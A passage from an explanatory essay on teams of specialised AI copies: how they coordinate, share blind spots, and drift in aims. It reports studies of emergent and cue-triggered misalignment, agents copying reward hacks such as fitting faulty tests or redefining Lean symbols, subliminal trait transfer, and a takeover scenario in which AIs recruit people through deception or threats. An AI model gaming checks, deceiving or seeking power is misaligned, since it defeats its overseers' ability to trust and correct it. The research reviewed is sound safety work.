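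The compiler builds Linux on three kinds of processor, but it produces slow code and relies on GCC for one stage of booting Linux. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. In a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the compiler expert Chris Lattner compared the compiler to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

The way a team is organised can matter as much as its model. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes two versions of a system at the coding company Cursor. Each had the same models and the same amount of time to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation. Running Grok 4.5, the new version passed 80% of a hidden test set within four hours, while the old one got so tangled that Cursor paused it before its second hour.

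In the new system, planners only divide up the work and workers only write code. Lin suspects this separation helps mainly by keeping irrelevant detail out of each agent's context, and less by letting agents work at the same time. If so, the benefit comes from specialising by context alone. Combining expensive planners with cheap workers gave similar quality to using one model throughout, but the costs were very different, so the cheapest good team may not be a team of copies.

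Coordination has also improved between generations of models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to write a fantasy game. Teams of 80 running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most of these were never merged, often because they conflicted. Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes because each agent kept largely to its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

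Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would move from prompting agents to cooperate to training them for it. Sonnet 5's results would fit that prediction, though greater general ability could also explain them.

### A thousand agents, and ten thousand

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995, and the task was to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes dozens of agents working for 11 days and writing roughly 6 billion tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded every statement, the smaller statements it depended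 on, and which statements still needed a proof.

Two months later a team of 1,000 agents did it again in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens and no special platform. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and all of them claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. This doesn't show that larger teams need less effort, because the second team had a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results that the first team had proved.

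OpenAI used an even larger team on an unsolved problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) proves that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, and includes a proof in Lean. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars. Each million dollars works out to about $1.14 per agent-hour.

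Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their help with harder problems levels off very quickly. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a huge team can solve an extremely hard problem, but the same model might have managed with 100 agents and more time. Naam's argument lacks evidence from huge teams, because it extrapolates the gains from much smaller experiments to a billion agents.

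*WybeCoder* (2026) offers a way to test whether a team makes good use of extra computing power when writing programs along with proofs that they are correct. With a given number of calls to the model, a developer can make one long attempt or two separate attempts of half the length. For a GPT-5 agent working step by step, two attempts became the better choice at about 22 calls. For a team that divided up the proof and shared its progress, one attempt stayed better until about 1,200 calls. Sharing therefore helped the team use roughly 55 times as many calls as the step-by-step agent before splitting into two independent teams would have worked better.

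None of these studies gave the same project to a team of people and recorded what each team spent on coordinating. Carlini thinks the compiler cost a fraction of what he would have cost working alone, and mathematicians had expected the Fermat project to take years, but both comparisons cover the whole job. A team of copies could waste most of its effort on coordination and still finish sooner and for less money, because each copy works fast and costs little. So these comparisons don't show whether copies spend less on coordination than people do.

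### Whether copies communicate without loss

Unlike people, identical copies of a language model can, in one sense, share everything. A model's internal state depends only on its weights and the tokens in its context, apart from tiny rounding differences. If one copy sends another its entire transcript, including its private reasoning, the second can reach the same state as the first.

A transcript may be very long. If ten agents each have a 100,000-token transcript and every agent reads all ten, each reads a million tokens and fills its context with things it doesn't need. Teams therefore send summaries, which lose information no matter who writes them. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this limit on how much one agent can take in as a basic constraint on when teams outperform single agents.

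Copies could also exchange their internal states directly. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors, for every token and stores some of them. An identical copy can load the stored vectors and continue without rereading the text. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 196,608 carries at most about 18 bits.

The extra bits are less useful than they seem, because between identical copies they add nothing to what the full transcript already determines and save only the time spent rereading. They also take up a lot of space. In a model that stores a quarter of a megabyte per token, a context of 100,000 tokens takes 25 gigabytes, while the text takes less than one megabyte.

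A copy also can't simply add another's stored vectors to its own. Each token's vectors depend on everything before it, so two sets computed separately differ from what one instance would have produced by reading both texts in order. Exchanging states works best when a copy starts from another's exact position, as when Hanson's designer splits into copies to work out the details.

Fine-tuning makes it harder for copies to exchange vectors because it changes what the vectors mean. Suppose the parent represents "tax deductible" as (1, 0) and "urgent" as (0, 1). After months of training, a tax specialist might represent "tax deductible" as (0.8, 0.6). A sibling that still uses the parent's encoding would decode this as mostly deductible and fairly urgent. With thousands of dimensions and dozens of layers, such errors can build up. A developer could train a converter from one variant to another,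 but 50 variants make 2,450 ordered pairs, so a group that large would need a common format. Alternatively, the developer could first consolidate the specialists into one model, so that every instance has the same weights again.

Kim and colleagues studied agents that communicated in text. They mention that sharing internal states directly, an emerging approach, might change their results. This is a fair point, since their overhead figures partly reflect the work of writing and reading messages.

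However, a better channel wouldn't help an agent that can't identify what to send. Anthropic tested this with groups of four instances choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four favoured the worse option, and the facts that would have reversed the choice were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. For most models, groups chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Groups of Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time.

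The copies could easily have shared all the decisive facts in a few messages. Anthropic points out that groups of people make the same mistake. They discuss what everyone already knows, and those with something new to add don't mention it or don't press the point. The copies did this despite having identical weights, although better models evidently do much better.

### Shared blind spots

Extra team members can catch mistakes, but only if they don't all make the same ones. Suppose each of three copies answers a question wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of a large enough group would almost never be wrong. If half of each copy's errors instead come from a blind spot they all share, the majority of three is wrong about 13% of the time, and even a thousand copies can't get below 10%.

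Copies in similar situations make very similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents could make anything impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

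In a third experiment, agents sharing a job queue all checked it many times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

These experiments measure how similar the copies' choices are, not how often two copies give the same wrong answer to the same question, which is what the voting example depends on. Copies' choices also differ more when their contexts differ. Two of Cursor's planners, each unaware of the other, designed the same part of a program in incompatible ways. Using copies can therefore leave a team without an independent second opinion, and it doesn't guarantee a common plan.

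Newer models are getting better at spotting unreliable agents. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, without warning it that any of them might. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy however often the scout lied, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. But an agent catches this kind of lie by noticing that honest reports contradict it, so this method can't catch a false belief that every copy shares.

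There is little evidence so far that the obvious remedy, adding a different model, works. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. On average, debating teams scored two percentage points higher than teams made only of the stronger model, and teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower. Most of the mixed teams paired a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, so they are a poor test of whether different blind spots help.

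Most of the large teams that did best had their work checked by something other than another copy. Lean rejects a faulty proof no matter how many agents believe it, and Carlini's agents could check their work against GCC and thousands of existing tests. The agents that made Anthropic's fantasy games had to judge for themselves whether a game was any good, and their games were too confusing for people to play.

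## Whether specialised copies keep the same aims and standards

Copies that share blind spots may also share aims, and the argument for copying partly relies on shared aims. Members of Bostrom's "copy clan" have a common goal by definition, but specialised copies could stop sharing one because of the training that specialises them, experience on the job, or the influence of other agents. In today's models, clearing a copy's context can usually undo the effects of experience and influence, but not those of training.

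### Training for a speciality

Narrow training can change far more than the skill it targets. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment, first reported in 2025, in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that each contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also began claiming that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

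On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, versus 0% for the original. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users intend.

Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of model for comparison. The first learned from secure code, the second learned to comply with harmful requests, and the third learned from the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because only the requests differed. They suspect that a model trained on insecure code picks up the bad intent that the answers seem to imply.

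In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, and the correct answers didn't. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is worrying because few developers would deliberately train a specialist on bad work, but they could easily overlook subtle errors.

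Reinforcement learning can have the same effect if it rewards wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks, but the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This is probably the more realistic danger for specialists, since developers often train them with automatic checkers that a model can learn to fool.

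Even harmless training data can weaken a copy's standards. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reviews research in which ordinary fine-tuning, including fine-tuning for biomedicine, finance and law, eroded a model's safety training. Such a copy may agree to requests that its parent would refuse, even though it hasn't acquired a harmful aim.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice. They found that a pattern of activity they call a "toxic persona" feature had become stronger. Artificially strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. A follow-up from OpenAI, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some other features had become weaker and that reactivating them could realign the model. So bad training seems to bring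 out a persona the model could already adopt.

If that is right, variants of one parent might go wrong in similar ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. But misaligned variants wouldn't necessarily share a plan. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so a company of such variants would be more unreliable than conspiratorial.

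### Repairs that leave a hidden fault

Emergent misalignment at first looked easy to repair. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, further training on 200 harmless examples removed all the misalignment that their tests could detect.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such repairs can leave a fault that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, the models gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time. Training on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also left some misalignment that code-like prompts could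 trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the person was bored on a fishing trip. They also retested training on examples in which users ask for insecure code for teaching, which was supposed to be harmless. GPT-4.1 trained on this data was misaligned too when the prompt said the task was educational.

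This is a particular problem for specialists, because the prompts they receive at work are the ones most like their training data. A general safety test could show that a tax specialist is harmless on other subjects without showing that it is harmless on tax.

### Experience on the job

A copy with sound weights may still depart from its instructions during a long job. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period while under pressure to pursue another goal, partly because they increasingly continued patterns already in their context as it grew longer.

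Newer models drift much less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise the profits of a simulated investment fund, while news and messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions instead. When all the money is invested, the drift score is the share in stocks that serve the wrong goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored at or very near zero.

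The newer models did worse when they took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with its whole history in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

Not all of this was a change of aims. In a related test, models often bought the right new stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited, so they may have understood the goal and pursued it badly. Clearer instructions reduced drift in some models, most of all GPT-5-mini. Thirty steps is also much shorter than months of work for one client. Menon and colleagues' experiment is more useful for showing how a predecessor's history can mislead a successor than for estimating how far today's agents drift by themselves.

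### The influence of other agents

Copies in a team read one another's work, so one copy can imitate another's lapse. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent could therefore fail the test or report it.

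Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted submission that cheated, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest submissions.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and held no examples of cheating, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this mostly to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

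Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test, even if it no longer looks like permission. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

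Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. None of the work had an "accepted" label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat, which may explain part of the gap. The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

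About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw. Accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models and two small open models, so the effect doesn't depend on agents being copies of one another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

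Cheating has also spread in less artificial settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team proving mathematical statements in Lean. One agent found that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the checker accepted the result. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking for good technique found fraudulent examples. An outside check like Lean therefore protects a team only if the agents can't change what it checks.

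Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another incident, in which agents seem to have picked up exploits from a message board. They probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Consolidating specialists into one model gives copies another way to influence each other. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered a strange form of this influence, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, without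 the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "cat".

This works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction, which also gives it the love of cats. In a different model, the same numbers don't correspond as well to that direction.

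Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile and a product of adapters. In their experiments, it disappeared with full fine-tuning and usually faded when the student's general instructions differed between training and testing.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) confirmed part of this. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, and a student with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. But other ways of limiting how much the weights could change also strengthened the effect, as did more data, so it isn't limited to adapters. They also found some weak transfer between different models.

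In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied a more harmful trait than a love of cats. They tested on-policy distillation, the method behind most of the successful consolidation described earlier. They first trained a teacher on bad advice or bad critiques in one subject, which made it misaligned. A student made from the same original model then learned from this teacher on harmless prompts.

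For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates of misaligned answers were as follows.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% |
| Student, after general prompts | 67.2% |
| Student, after mathematics problems | 24.5% |

The general prompts included requests for advice, so the teacher could push the student fairly directly towards bad advice. The mathematics result is better evidence of a hidden influence, but the effect is much smaller. In a separate test, removing the student's misaligned answers before each update did not change how misaligned it became.

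Developers who consolidate specialists usually derive the teachers and the student from one parent, which favours this effect. A fault in a single specialist could pass into the combined model and then into every instance of it. Checking the training text might not reveal the fault, so the developer would have to check the teachers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merging weights directly may also produce a model that behaves unsafely in ways that none of its constituents did.

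Good teachers can also pass on good behaviour by the same route. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, the students went back to behaving almost as well as the original model. A frozen copy of the parent, like the extra teacher in *Branch and Consolidate*, might therefore protect against bad specialists as well as forgetting. Askin and colleagues used one teacher at a time, so their results don't show what happens when one faulty specialist teaches alongside eleven sound ones.

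### Resetting copies to a saved state

Vaid's experiments include a near test of Shulman's resets. Agents first worked on a problem where they could see an accepted cheat, then moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat.

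The reset therefore removed most of the bad influence, even though the notes survived. It couldn't bring cheating below 32%, because that much came from the model and its instructions, which the fresh agent shared. Vaid didn't measure how much useful knowledge the notes preserved. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that passing on a full history is riskier, since several models continued their predecessor's drift along with its work. A short summary that someone has checked is probably a reasonable compromise for many jobs, although it will omit whatever the copy learned but couldn't put into words.

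Resetting the agents isn't enough if they then return to the same shared files. A fresh copy that opens a team record containing an accepted cheat is in the same position as the agents in Vaid's main experiments. But a team also keeps much of what it has learned in shared files, so an operator can't simply delete them. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

A reset also can't repair a fault in the saved state, so developers need to test that state before copying it. Suppose a specialist does something harmful in one job out of a thousand. A test of 500 typical jobs has about a 61% chance of missing the fault, and a 95% chance of detecting it takes about 3,000 jobs. If 100,000 copies each do one job a day, the fault will cause about 100 incidents daily. If it appears only in response to a cue that the tests don't include, as in Dubiński and colleagues'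 experiments, more tests of the same kind won't find it.

A single saved state does make a fault easier to study once somebody notices it. An operator can reproduce the exact conditions as often as needed, and a successful repair reaches every copy at the next reset.

### Uniform copies and varied people

Employees in human organisations never start with identical aims, and firms spend a lot on contracts, supervision and audits to manage the differences. One benefit of these differences is that a dishonest employee usually works among people who don't share the same fault.

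Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1% chance of being willing to falsify accounts. About ten of them will be, and a rule that two people must sign each account fails only when both are dishonest, which happens in about one in 10,000 pairs. If the staff are instead copies of one saved state with a 1% chance of the same fault, the expected number of dishonest workers is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are dishonest and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. A second signature then adds no protection, because the two signers are either both honest or both dishonest.

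Real employees aren't independent either. Vaid expected agents to copy accepted cheats because psychologists have found that people break rules more readily after seeing others do it. But Vaid didn't run the experiment on people, so we can't tell from it whether cheating spreads faster among copies. It is clearer that copies have more uniform faults than employees do, at least before the copies specialise. Specialised copies fall somewhere in between, because they share any faults inherited from their parent but have each acquired others in training.

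An operator could regain some of the variety of a human workforce by using a different company's model as the checker. Claude Opus 5.5 would have been an excellent checker in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The operator would have to test the checker on the work it will check.

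## How far specialised copies would add to an AI's power

If the copies became experts in their fields, coordinated reasonably well and kept the same aims, the group would have specialists in every field, as many as its computers could run. Writers disagree sharply about how much power this would bring.

### Outnumbering people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks copying could let AI overpower humanity. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that even an AI about as capable as a person would be dangerous if enough copies of it worked together. Many earlier writers, including Bostrom, imagined an AI far cleverer than any person.

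He assumes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power that trained the AI could then run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population and over a thousand times the staff of Google. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

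Karnofsky was imagining an AI built in about 2036, but the hardware may arrive much sooner. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion agents with cheap models.

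An agent isn't yet a full substitute for a worker, though. A year earlier, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. So Karnofsky's numbers now look fairly realistic, and the doubt is mostly about what each copy could do, which specialising would improve.

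Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. His essay is about whether they could succeed, and he leaves their motives for later.

### Skill and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, argued in a 2017 essay that an AI could not rapidly make itself vastly more intelligent. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He adds that people's surroundings currently limit them more than their brains do, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. If he is right, copying a mind a million times would reproduce only one of the things that made it capable.

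Chollet's essay argued that extremely intelligent people don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in the essay but disliked most of it, and he offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples to this claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), answered that big gaps in cognitive ability bring big gaps in the power to shape an environment. The usual example is that humans turned forests into farms and chimpanzees in the same forests never did.

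Chollet's argument is more convincing about one mind than about a population of 300 million. Such a population could keep records, build software tools and criticise its members' work, which is much of what a civilisation does for people. Its members would also start with knowledge learned from human writing. But they would have no laboratories, farms or courts of their own.

The journalist Timothy Lee's argument suggests that the copies would lack specialised knowledge. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he points out that computing power can be useful for any task, while extensive knowledge of French literature won't help an AI design a rocket. Much of the knowledge that matters is in private databases and people's heads, so Lee expects rocket companies to make the best AI for designing rockets, or at least to help make it. He also doubts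 that weapons makers would share their knowledge with a rogue AI.

Lee also imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 wouldn't give her a superhuman understanding, and he suspects that AIs will level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. Mathematics has been an exception because computers can check proofs, so an AI can discover new mathematics without information from outside the data centre. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem this way, although the answer was in no textbook. Lee's point still applies to fields where new knowledge has to come from outside.

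In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) thinks this includes most fields. Reed argues that AIs get good at what they practise, and that for most jobs the available text describes the work without recording the steps. For example, there is plenty of online advice about the card game Dominion, and models can write plausible advice too, but Reed finds that Claude isn't great at playing it. Programming is an exception because the available text includes the code, which is the work itself. AI companies hope to make models learn more from less data, but Reed replies that this won't help where there is no relevant data.

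The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed expects AIs that improve themselves inside an isolated data centre to get better at tests without getting much better at the work. Reed admits this is partly a guess, and it is a stronger argument against isolation than against copying. A thousand copies working in a thousand firms would get the practice Reed says they need, and far more of it than any employee gets. A commenter on the essay expects companies to start with the easiest industries and gain more general skill from there. Reed thinks that AI companies might take over industries one at a time and that whoever holds the data has more power than they realise.

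### Dividing the computers

Every running copy takes computing power that the owner could use for something else. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. It allots 35% to experiments for AI research and 20% to generating training data. If the company gave everything to the copies, it could run nearly 17 million of them, but they would have no computing power left to test their ideas.

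There are signs of this limit at OpenAI. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum user read the charts in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) as showing that researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. A shortage of computing power would explain this, but so would larger or better-chosen experiments.

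EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, in answer to a hypothetical survey question, OpenAI's median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents. That is a large share when experiments are scarce, so the researchers evidently find the agents very useful.

Progress can still speed up under this limit. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation, evaluated Anthropic and found that progress in capabilities had doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. The result is hard to assess because the public version of the evaluation leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. O'Shei argues that engineers who work several times faster mostly end up waiting for computers to test their ideas.

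The supply of computing power is fixed only in the short term. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. But Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand appears to be growing much faster than supply, so an owner who wants more copies has to outbid other users.

No single owner has all of this capacity either. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. If the world's chips could run 200 million agents and one company controlled a tenth of those chips, it could run 20 million copies, a workforce about the size of Canada's. If it divided them equally among 1,000 fields, it would have 20,000 doctors, compared with about a million in the United States.

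### Experiments that take a year

Suppose a research project takes two years of reading, planning and analysis and one year of growing plants. If a thousand copies finish the first part in a week, the project takes about a year instead of three. A million copies would save less than another week. If the project needs five year-long rounds of growing plants, and each depends on the results of the last, it takes at least five years, however many copies work on it.

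Surveys suggest that scientists have begun to meet this limit. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. Hall cautions that the scientists came from online panels, which may have too many frequent AI users.

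A backlog of untested ideas can grow even while research speeds up. For example, a laboratory might once have thought of ten ideas a month and tested all ten. If it now thinks of 20 with AI and tests 12, its backlog grows by eight a month, although it is testing 20% more than before. The backlog grows because AI has sped up the production of ideas more than it has sped up testing.

One answer is to run many tests at once. Lee mentions that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of the light bulb. If each trial takes a week, testing them all would take about 31 years at one workbench but only a week at 1,600. Copies could plan and supervise all the trials, but somebody would still have to supply the workbenches. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can do only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work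 with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

Another answer is to choose better experiments. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. According to Google DeepMind, its Co-Scientist system, which had not seen the unpublished result, gave five possible explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years, but it was the team's experiments that showed it was right.

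Lee put his doubts about trial and error to Bostrom, who replied that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that are likely to work even if some measurements are uncertain, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Lee accepts that AIs could speed up research this way, but still thinks most of the work comes after the idea. Bostrom's reply is plausible for machines and materials, where the laws are known and simulation can eliminate many bad designs. It is harder to apply to new drugs, because nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to skip the trials.

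Simulation is weakest where the missing information is about people. Reed argues that customers' preferences for a new product don't exist as data until the product is on sale, so no simulator could supply them in advance. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of research will have advanced less than the digital parts by 2030, and that there will be strong incentives to speed up whatever is holding research back.

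### Fields with slow or unclear feedback

A specialised variant also needs a way to tell good work from bad. A legal specialist might handle 10,000 disputes at once, far more than any lawyer sees in a lifetime, but if each takes two years to settle, it has to wait two years for its first result. By then the law may have changed, and it may still be unclear whether the client won because of the advice.

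Tests that a program can mark are quicker but can be misleading. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that pass the automatic marking on SWE-bench, a programming test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on such tests with OpenAI's internal records. The forecast length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time is 33 times the length found in the records.

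Agents' skills are also uneven within one company. From August to mid-October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. A lack of feedback probably doesn't explain the lower rate, because a program can test whether such code works and how fast it is. The agents may instead lack knowledge of OpenAI's own systems, or the coding tasks may be harder.

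The agents are improving quickly in any case. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the rise may not come from improved skill.

Copies could seek feedback by asking experts to mark their work, taking small jobs before large ones, or trying two versions of a product on different customers. Feedback from ordinary use helps less with hard problems. An Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). A developer that learns from its users will therefore get the least practice material for the problems scientists find hardest.

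### Property, licences and trust

A copy trained in law may know as much as a barrister and still have no right to appear in court. It also can't own the servers it runs on or open a bank account in its own name. Karnofsky thinks AIs could get around this by using honest offers, deception or threats to recruit people who would rent servers and hold property for them. He adds that some people might make deals with an AI directly. Either way, the AI depends on what people are willing to do.

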